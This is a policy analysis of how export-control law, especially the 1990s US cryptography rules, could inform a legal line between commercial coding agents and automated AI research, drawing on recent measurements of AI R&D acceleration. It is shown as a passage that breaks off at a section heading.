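# Export controls on dual-use software as a precedent for separating coding agents from automated AI research

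## What line is being asked for, and why look to export controls?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Much of what they cover is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian uses and uses that a government wants to restrict. Software is hard to control this way because the same program can protect a bank's records or an army's orders, and anyone who has it can easily copy it. Governments have still tried for decades to control some software, first encryption programs and later tools for breaking into computers.

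Legislators and researchers now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence. Some want to restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI by choosing, coding and running experiments and interpreting the results. Many of them would still like businesses to keep their coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. A retailer might use one to fix a fault in its checkout page and test the repair.

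Coding agents are hard to separate from AI research because AI companies use them to build AI. Stuff reported that Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to businesses, generated 80% of the new code in Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from less than 5% in February 2025. Humans directly supervised that work, and production code is not research, but OpenAI's research team uses coding agents too, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. It says AI is improving quickly at engineering, but the evidence on taste is less clear. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to train their successors), reports that many observers still see a large gap between coding agents and recursive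 self-improvement, because human engineers organise, direct and evaluate what the agents do. If they are right, the difference lies largely in what the agent is assigned to do and who directs it, and a regulator cannot determine either by examining the product.

In the United States, the demand for a line has reached Congress. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Other bills avoid having to draw the line because they are much broader or much milder. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes pausing all advanced AI development until a federal regulator is running. A bill from George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would only have a federal centre monitor how far AI systems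 can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

The other route is an agreement between rival states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous AI research, while preserving access to current, safe applications. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how inspectors might detect forbidden research and notes that companies could keep serving existing models. It deliberately leaves open where the boundary of "restricted research" should fall.

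A narrow line is attractive because, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, broad restrictions would forgo the benefits of AI development. IFP wants any policy to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, a position it took in response to a July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to "pace" automated AI development. The remaining problem is to define which activity needs permission, in words that a company can follow and an official can check.

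### Why export law is the nearest record

Unlike most product rules, which either permit a thing or forbid it, export controls have had to do both with the same product, including software, depending on its features, buyer and purpose. By 1996 controls on cryptography had been in place for many years, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study for the US National Academies. Officials wrote rules, companies objected or found ways around them, and officials rewrote the rules, much of it in public. This left a record of specific wordings and their results, which the AI proposals do not yet have.

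Export controls are an imperfect fit because they apply when something passes from one party to another, usually across a border, and a company that runs AI experiments on its own computers may transfer nothing. Even when software crosses a border, enforcement is harder than for goods because officers can inspect a shipment of microelectronics, as CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* points out, but have no equivalent way to inspect a download.

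The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department runs the older International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, services and related technical data on the US Munitions List. According to the National Research Council, the munitions list covered broad categories of things "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with them, while the Commerce list defined its items by performance.

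The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary body of 42 states that works by consensus. Since 1996 it has maintained common control lists for arms and dual-use goods, which each member applies through its own law. Its early software entries mostly covered software tied to controlled hardware, according to CSIS. Controls on software in its own right came later.

### The terms, with an example of each

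An exporter starts from the control list, the published list of items that may need a government licence before export, depending on their destination. The exporter finds the item's entry, looks up the destination on a country chart and works through ten general prohibitions, in the order BIS sets out. The American list, the Commerce Control List, had more than 3,000 items when CSIS described it. It includes horses for export by sea and unprocessed red cedar logs, which BIS controls because of short supply rather than security.

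Many entries on export control lists set a technical threshold, a value of some measurable property at or above which the control applies. One entry covers valves with a nominal size of 5 mm or greater that also have a bellows seal and a body or lining made of certain metals. An otherwise identical 4 mm valve falls outside the entry, and anyone can check the size by measuring the valve.

Export controls can also use a performance threshold to distinguish between kinds of know-how. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Manufacturing techniques A, B and C get a factory to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E count as "required" technology, because only they are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the threshold. Applying this test means identifying which techniques make the difference. That may be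 hard with AI research, since ordinary programming goes into nearly every step.

When a numerical threshold can't define what is controlled, drafters often use the term "specially designed". An item meets this test if its makers developed it for a listed purpose or if it has features peculiar to that purpose. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which uses a coded signal to trigger another device. Somebody could use one to set off explosives, but it is not "specially designed" for detonation because its limited range and simple coding are not what detonation equipment needs. A device with longer range, stronger protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test.

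The definition also excludes screws, bolts and springs, whatever machine they go into, as BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* shows. It excludes software that was developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind, if this is supported by documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or patent applications. Because this exclusion depends on what the developers intended, a buyer's later use does not remove it. The munitions rules have their own "specially designed" test, and eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* opens in very similar words.

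Two other kinds of rule are based on purpose and identity. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what the recipient will do with an item. A manufacturer might sell a laser to an eye clinic without a licence but need one to sell the same laser to a buyer it knows will use it to make missiles. An end-user control depends on who the recipient is. The same laser needs a licence if the buyer is on a government list of restricted parties, even if the buyer says it wants to engrave trophies.

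Both depend heavily on what the seller knows. BIS tells exporters to watch for "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. A seller who sees one must ask questions. Otherwise, the seller may generally take the customer's word, but may not deliberately avoid information, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. This standard is workable for lasers because an unlikely buyer stands out. A software company ordering a coding agent does not, whatever it plans to do with the agent.

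Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has suggested a rule for AI that combines the two. Under his proposal, in a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else kept access. Howard does not favour a slowdown himself, but he argued that people who do should restrict the leader first.

End-use and end-user controls can apply to goods that are not on the control list, in which case lawyers call them catch-all rules. BIS gives the pick-up truck as an example of an unlisted item, which falls in the residual class EAR99. Most buyers abroad can get one without a licence. But the supplemental rules in Part 744 of the EAR may still apply to EAR99 items, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Export due diligence measures highlighted in BIS guidance*, so a truck for a weapons programme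 may need a licence. Catch-all rules mean that officials don't have to foresee every dangerous item, but they leave much of the judgement to the seller.

A licence is permission to export, usually with conditions. Under the munitions rules that the National Research Council described, a licence covered a particular recipient and stated uses, and it could forbid passing the item on to others. The exporter had to write the restrictions into the sales contract. If the foreign buyer broke them, the US government could prosecute, cut off further exports or complain to the buyer's government, and the exporter could sue. The council found these remedies "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", though officials did use them.

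A licence exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without an individual licence if stated conditions are met. License Exception AGR, for example, lets American companies send agricultural goods, including bottled water, to Cuba. Exceptions allow a government to keep a broad entry on the control list while freeing most of the trade under it.

These rules also apply within the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as a "deemed export". Permanent residents are exempt. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which most customers receive software, according to BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. A laboratory needs no deemed-export licence to teach a visiting scientist to operate a fermenter, but it may well need one to show the same visitor unpublished technical data for building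 a controlled filter, according to BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, high-technology research institutions and computer companies among the organisations that typically hold such licences, so this part of export law already operates inside research groups.

Two exemptions from the EAR protect open science. The first covers published information, so a student may take a chemistry textbook anywhere, though BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* excludes encryption code from that rule. The second covers fundamental research, which BIS defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A university study of salmonella with open results qualifies. If an institution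 or company decides to keep the results to itself, they can become subject to BIS's rules again. The exemption covers only knowledge and software, so a researcher who wants to send the pathogen itself to a colleague abroad may still need a licence.

The EAR separately define "basic scientific research" as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical goal. Much of the research inside frontier AI companies would probably qualify for neither exemption, since it is secret and commercial. An academic who published a better training method could qualify for both, even if the method greatly sped up AI development, because neither exemption depends on how dangerous the result is.

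### Over-capture and under-capture

A line of any of these kinds can fail by over-capturing, which means restricting activity that its drafters did not mean to restrict, or by under-capturing, which means missing activity that they did. If a government required licences for every device that sends a coded signal, it would over-capture garage door openers and car keys. If it required them only for devices that the maker sells as detonators, it would under-capture, because the maker could change the label.

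For AI, over-capture might mean that a hospital's programmers need a licence for their coding agent because it could in principle train a model. Under-capture might mean that an AI company continues restricted research by splitting it into ordinary-looking programming tasks for an exempt coding agent. A small case of over-capture has already occurred under a company's own rule. R&D World reported that outside researchers measuring how well AI systems do research could not fully test Anthropic's commercial model Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited it on frontier AI research tasks.

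Drafters often reduce one error by increasing the other, as when they raise or lower a threshold. They can also make both errors at once by choosing the wrong property to regulate. A licence rule for long-range signalling devices would cover the remote control for a farm gate and miss a short-range detonator. Wrongly including a company is the easier error to notice, because the company has good reason to complain. Companies that the rule wrongly misses are likely to keep quiet, so an absence of reported violations is weak evidence that the rule is working.

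## How different are a coding agent and an automated AI researcher?

In a coding agent, a language model opens and changes files, runs commands and reads the output, repeating this cycle until a check passes or it reaches a limit. An automated AI researcher would use the same cycle for at least part of its work. The less that AI research requires beyond this cycle, the harder it is to write a rule that restricts one kind of system without restricting the other.

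### The steps of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four steps: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The results help researchers decide what to try next, so the steps form a loop. Designing an experiment involves writing and debugging code, which is what coding agents are for. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure. AI systems also help analyse the results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs.

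A commercial coding agent therefore already performs much of the middle of the loop. It also makes small versions of the choices at either end, because finding out why a program crashes means guessing at a cause, testing the guess and choosing the next one. In an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of the company's training jobs, and an engineer gave its model Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tracked down the fault as a web developer would, trying one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging option, then reproducing the crash and confirming a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

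Larger choices, such as which question to spend the next three months on, are harder to automate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It sorts the work by the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, watch runs and make programs faster. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. The report also ranks AI research tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy.

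Newer figures from OpenAI do not follow the ladder neatly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs successfully but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. They also completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The agents were better at monitoring experiments than at some of the engineering that supposedly comes first, so a legislator could not assume that a coding agent cannot do anything above the bottom rung.

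### Five tasks for one agent

Five invented but ordinary jobs show where the overlap lies. Suppose that the same commercial agent does all of them.

For example, a web shop's automated test makes a trial purchase with a discount code and fails because the total is off by a penny. A coding agent runs the test, reads the error, finds that the program rounds the price too early, changes one line and runs the test again.

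The sales forecasts from a retailer's machine learning model have become worse. The agent examines the data loader, the part of the program that reads records and feeds them to the model in batches. It counts the records going in and coming out, and finds that the loader drops every sale from a branch that writes dates differently.

A software company might ask a coding agent to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one piece of arithmetic on the graphics chips also used to train AI models. The agent rewrites the kernel, checks that its results still match the original's, times it and tries another version.

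A hospital wants a language model to summarise discharge letters. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on the hospital's own letters. Nobody knows the best settings in advance, so an agent runs a sweep. It trains a dozen versions with different settings, compares their errors on letters it kept out of training, and proposes a narrower range of settings for the next dozen.

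A researcher at a frontier lab has an idea for a new training algorithm, a different rule for adjusting a model as it learns. A coding agent writes the rule into the lab's code, trains small models with the old and new rules, compares the results and suggests which rule to try on a bigger model.

In all five jobs, the agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step. The jobs differ mostly in the agent's surroundings.

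| Task | Compute | Data | Codebase | Purpose | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test | A laptop | Made-up orders | The shop's website | A correct bill | Shoppers |
| Data loader | An ordinary server | Sales records | A forecasting system | Better stock orders | The retailer's planners |
| GPU kernel | One or a few GPUs | Arrays of test numbers | A library of numerical programs | Faster arithmetic | Anyone who uses the library |
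| Fine-tuning sweep | Several GPUs for some hours | Patient letters | Standard training scripts | Readable summaries | Doctors |
| Training algorithm | A few GPUs, later perhaps thousands | General training text | The lab's private training code | A stronger next model | The lab |

The hospital's sweep and the lab's test are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both involve training several models, comparing their scores and choosing what to train next, and in their early stages they may use similar amounts of computing power. A rule against AI systems that "design and run machine-learning experiments" would be too broad, because it would also cover the hospital, which is running experiments but not trying to advance AI.

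The kernel poses the opposite problem. Making code run faster is on the lowest rung of the CSET ladder, and a video company might want it as much as an AI company does. But a faster kernel can let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If the software company publishes the library, the lab benefits without using the agent for AI research.

Anthropic measures this sort of skill by giving each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as the speed-up to expect in real training, because it depends on how slow the starting code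 was. The comparison between models still holds, and it shows large progress on a task that is both ordinary performance engineering and a small-scale version of AI research.

Even writing ordinary software can produce training material. One AI company employee at the CSET workshop was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and gets scores. A mock shop that a web developer builds to test a checkout page could become such an environment with little change.

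### Turning a coding agent into an experimenter

A coding agent can be turned into an automated AI researcher with no more than a page of instructions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small project called autoresearch in March 2026. It contains a program that trains a small language model on a single GPU, a fixed file for preparing data and scoring the result, and an instruction file in plain English. The user opens an ordinary coding agent in the folder and tells it to follow the instructions.

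The agent then edits the training program, trains the model for five minutes and checks the model's score on text it has not seen. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. It can run all night, at about a dozen experiments an hour. Users of Karpathy's tool shape the research by rewriting the instruction file and leave the code to the agent.

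The project is small, and a person chose both the goal and the score. But the agent carries out every step of the loop, including choosing what to try next, without a special research model. A rule for products sold as AI researchers would not cover it, because the product is a coding agent and the research part is a text file that anyone can write.

In a more ambitious test in April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had again picked the problem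 and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### Is research judgement a separate skill?

People chose the question in both projects, which is the main reason to think that coding agents and AI researchers differ in kind. The missing ability is "research taste", which the Institute for Progress separates from engineering. It includes choosing the question, knowing which results to trust, and knowing when to give up on an approach. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals.

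The way AI models are trained gives a reason to expect those gaps to persist. AI companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. A computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new research direction was worth a year's work. The same method may therefore not produce models that are good at judging research.

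METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has begun testing models' judgement directly. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. However, METR's rating of the best models at designing evaluations has risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

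Anthropic's evidence on judgement is also mixed. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to then, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models seem to be getting better at avoiding detours, which is part of research judgement, but they were still well behind a researcher who was choosing well.

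Choosing between research ideas may be easier to automate than generating them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Anthropic also argues that judgement matters less than it seems to, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an organisation can go much faster while people still make all the important decisions, because each person directs far more work. Anthropic has an interest in portraying progress as rapid, but the argument does not depend on its figures. A lab with good researchers can use agents that lack good taste, as long as they can carry out the researchers' ideas, and a commercial coding agent already does much of that.

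This makes judgement a poor dividing line, even if it is a separate skill. A rule covering only AI systems that can choose research questions would leave a lab free to speed up everything else. How much that would matter depends on how much automating the rest has sped up AI progress.

### How much faster has AI research become?

Most available measurements cover ability or activity, and few cover the pace of progress. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes. Two years later, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, and the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are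 improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reports. The tasks mostly involve software and have checkable answers, so the measure covers the engineering side of research better than the choice of research questions.

The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

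Agents do less well on the work AI companies give them than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of agents' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete with an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from inside Google, and the gap had been growing. Real tasks come with vague instructions and depend on information that isn't written down. The companies' figures may understate progress, because staff give better agents harder work. Still, the gap is too large to treat a time horizon as a measure of how much research an agent can take over.

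OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The tools behind the change are coding agents, which researchers run throughout the day, often several at a time. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. The Rundown AI points out that these sums use OpenAI's list prices and may not match its costs. They also measure use rather than research progress, since an agent can run up a large bill on an experiment that produces no useful knowledge.

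At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the production code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

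METR has come closest to measuring the effect on AI progress itself. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The central estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

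METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A regulator would want the same evidence and face the same objection to disclosing it.

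Even people with inside access can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used the private version of the same report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

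### Why better data may not settle the matter

Participants in the CSET workshop agreed that AI companies already use AI to build AI, but disagreed about where this would lead. Some expected each improvement to automate more of the research and so bring the next improvement sooner, until people had almost no part in it. Others thought that progress would level off, either because further gains would become too hard to find or because tasks that are hard to automate would limit the overall speed. The second reason follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If half the time on a job goes to coding and half to judgement, making the coding instantaneous only doubles the speed of the whole job. A further possibility was that research would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do, so it might speed up greatly while people remained central to it.

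Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not decide between these views, because each side can explain away apparent counterevidence. If agents fail at a task, one side sees a lasting barrier and the other sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. If agents succeed, the sceptics can reply that the task was unusually easy to specify and check. Reactions in November 2026 fitted this pattern. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from METR's findings at Anthropic that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Twelve days later, Naam argued from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that such forecasts were badly wrong.

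The disagreement affects how much separating the two activities would achieve. If human judgement limits how fast AI research moves, governments can leave coding agents alone at little risk and need only watch for the automation of judgement. But if each gain from automation speeds up the next, coding agents already contribute to the acceleration that the rule is meant to slow, and exempting them would leave much of it unregulated.

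Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would show more clearly how automated AI research is becoming. They include how researchers divide their time, how far AI takes part in major decisions, which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how much of a company's research spending goes on computing. They recommend using several together, since none tracks automation perfectly. Most of the metrics describe a company or its models as a whole, so they would help a government see whether automation was increasing, but an official could not use them to decide whether a particular job counted as research. The metric that comes closest to allowing this is a breakdown of how a company uses its computing power, but Chan and colleagues note that somebody still has to develop the systems to classify those uses.

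## How did the United States draw a line through cryptography in the 1990s?

Encryption turns a readable message into ciphertext, which nobody should be able to read without the right key. The keys here are strings of ones and zeros, and an eavesdropper can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and no computer could try every value of a 128-bit key. Key length therefore gave officials a number to put in a rule. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, was a familiar benchmark. It used 56-bit keys, although IBM's original design had used 128, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

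The government feared losing signals intelligence, which it gathers by intercepting foreign communications. The National Research Council found that senior intelligence officials expected to lose some of it in the long run whatever they did, so the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption. Licensing also let officials learn what companies were building and influence it. The Commerce Department's review of the controls, *Encryption*, adds that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans. But banks and ordinary businesses wanted the same protection, often from the same products.

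Until 1983, the State Department licensed every export of cryptography individually. Officials relaxed that rule in steps over the next 17 years, and they drew a different kind of line at almost every step.

| Date | Change | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | One licence can cover sales to many users | An approved distribution arrangement |
| 1987–1990 | Products that do not keep messages secret move to Commerce | The product's function |
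| 1992 | Mass-market 40-bit software gets quick approval | Key length and type of cipher |
| 30 December 1996 | Most remaining encryption moves to Commerce, and companies can export 56-bit products | The exporter's business plans |
| June 1997 | Exported browsers can use 128-bit encryption with approved banks | Who runs the server |
| 22 September 1998 | Banks in listed countries can receive encryption of any key length | The buyer and the use |
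| 14 January 2000 | Most buyers can receive encryption of any key length | Whether the buyer is a government |

### Encryption as a munition

The United States started with a very broad entry on its Munitions List, which covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Whether software fell under the entry depended only on what it could do. The 1993 version of the regulations, printed in the Federal Register, also covered submarines, aircraft carriers and nerve agents.

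A company that was unsure which list covered its product could ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction decision. In one case, the department classified a disk of cryptographic software as a "defense article". A ruling that placed a product under Commerce was valuable because Commerce reviewed each product only once. Even then, the State Department usually transferred only the object code, the machine-readable form, and kept the source code on the munitions list because source code is easier for a buyer to modify.

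An entry that defines software by what it can do is hard to evade, but this one covered a great deal of civilian software. Most of the later drafting added exceptions.

### The 40-bit rule

In 1992 the US government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, on a fast way to move mass-market software to the Commerce list. A program qualified if it encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, and its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

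A limit on key length alone would have been easy to get around, so the arrangement had further conditions. Neither users nor other programs could be allowed to change the cipher or lengthen its keys. A program with both ciphers was not allowed to encrypt the same data with one and then the other, because the result might have been harder to break. The conditions also limited the strength of the separate method that two computers use to agree on a key.

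Officials checked the cipher with a "test vector". They gave the company a piece of text and a key, the company encrypted the text with its product, and the officials compared the result with the known correct answer. A match showed that the product used the approved cipher correctly. It could not show that users would be unable to alter the product, so the company also had to explain in writing how it had prevented that. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996), which carried these conditions over to Commerce, such a review took seven working days. An ordinary licence could take 40 days. (The bureau is now called BIS.)

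The 40-bit threshold was easy to apply, but nobody seems to have derived it from an estimate of risk. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for it, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. By early 1996, outsiders had broken messages encrypted with 40-bit keys. The State Department had also published the detailed conditions in a newsletter rather than in the official register of regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

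### Exemptions by function

Besides keeping messages secret, encryption algorithms can confirm who is logging in or show whether anybody has altered a file. Officials judged that making these other uses easier was worth the risk, and by 1990 they had moved control of all products without a secrecy function to the Commerce Department.

These exemptions were defined by what a product could not do. A cash machine that encrypted customers' PINs was exempt, for example, as long as it did not allow "encryption of files or text" beyond what protecting the PIN required. The 1996 Commerce list had similar exemptions for civilian mobile phones that could not encrypt a call from end to end, and for some pay-television receivers. An engineer could check these limits by examining the product, without asking what the buyer planned to do with it.

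Banking equipment got a more generous exemption, with no limit on key length. The equipment had to be specially designed for banking or money transactions, and restricted to that use. According to the National Research Council, security officials thought the world's financial system deserved strong protection. Banks were also the main customers for encryption when the government wrote the exemption.

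The export controls made an exception for financial encryption. Martin Minow, who had attended a court hearing on the controls, wondered how an encryption algorithm could "know" that it was encrypting a financial transaction. Broiles (1996), in *ITAR financial crypto exception*, replied on a mailing list that it did not need to, because people decided at the time of export whether the whole system was designed for financial use and limited to it. They could decide this for a cash machine, which has a few fixed functions, but it was much harder for a web browser, which might carry both bank payments and private letters.

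The exemptions for other functions were hard to use because exempt and controlled functions often shared code. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a network, could also encrypt their connections, though only a small part of its code supported this. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. As far as the National Research Council knew, nobody had asked for a formal ruling on a version that only checked identities. One company told the council that it had stripped all encryption from a product, even though some of it probably qualified for an exemption. The controls therefore affected more software than their wording required, because companies did not know about the exemption or did not trust it.

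A function-based exemption for coding agents could have the same problem, because a cautious developer might limit ordinary debugging along with AI research.

### 56 bits in exchange for a plan

On 30 December 1996 the government moved all remaining encryption to the Commerce list, except items specifically designed or adapted for military use. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) states that the move "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Unless an exception applied, exporters still needed a licence for every destination but Canada.

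Commerce also withheld several of its usual exemptions from encryption software. The software stayed under control even if it had been published or produced in fundamental research, and officials did not have to relax a control even when foreign companies sold an equivalent product. The Bureau of Export Administration justified this treatment by arguing that it was controlling software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not for any ideas it might convey. The controls therefore covered encryption source code on a diskette but not the same code printed in a book. Putting the code on a website counted as an export unless the site had safeguards, such as a check that every computer requesting the code was in the United States.

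The rule defined the export of encryption software as sending it abroad or transferring it to a foreign embassy. Unlike the usual export rules, it did not count sharing the software with foreign colleagues inside the United States as a "deemed export". A separate provision required Americans to get a licence before giving foreigners technical help intended to aid them in developing controlled encryption abroad. Teaching cryptography was not enough by itself to show that intent.

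The main concession was a two-year bargain over "key recovery". A product with key recovery let officials with legal authority read the encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A company might store copies of its employees' keys with an approved agent. The agent had to supply a key within two hours of a valid request, and its staff needed either a security clearance or a clean criminal record and a favourable credit check. The product's encryption had to remain disabled until the key was recoverable. Products that met these conditions could use a licence exception at any key length.

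Few products with key recovery existed yet, so Commerce let manufacturers export 56-bit products without it until the end of 1998 if they submitted a satisfactory plan for developing or marketing products that had it. The plan had to include milestones, and permission lasted six months at a time. To renew it, a manufacturer had to report its progress, which the bureau compared with the plan.

This made the right to export a product depend on the rest of the company's business. If two firms made identical 56-bit programs and only one had an approved plan, only that firm could use the exception. The product still needed a technical review, but officials also had to judge the company's "good faith efforts", such as the scale of its research and marketing. By 30 September 1997, nine months into the scheme, 40 companies had submitted plans, and the bureau had approved 32 and rejected none. Only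 eight companies had asked for reviews of actual key-recovery products. Some companies told the bureau that there was no market for key recovery.

### Products with a socket for encryption

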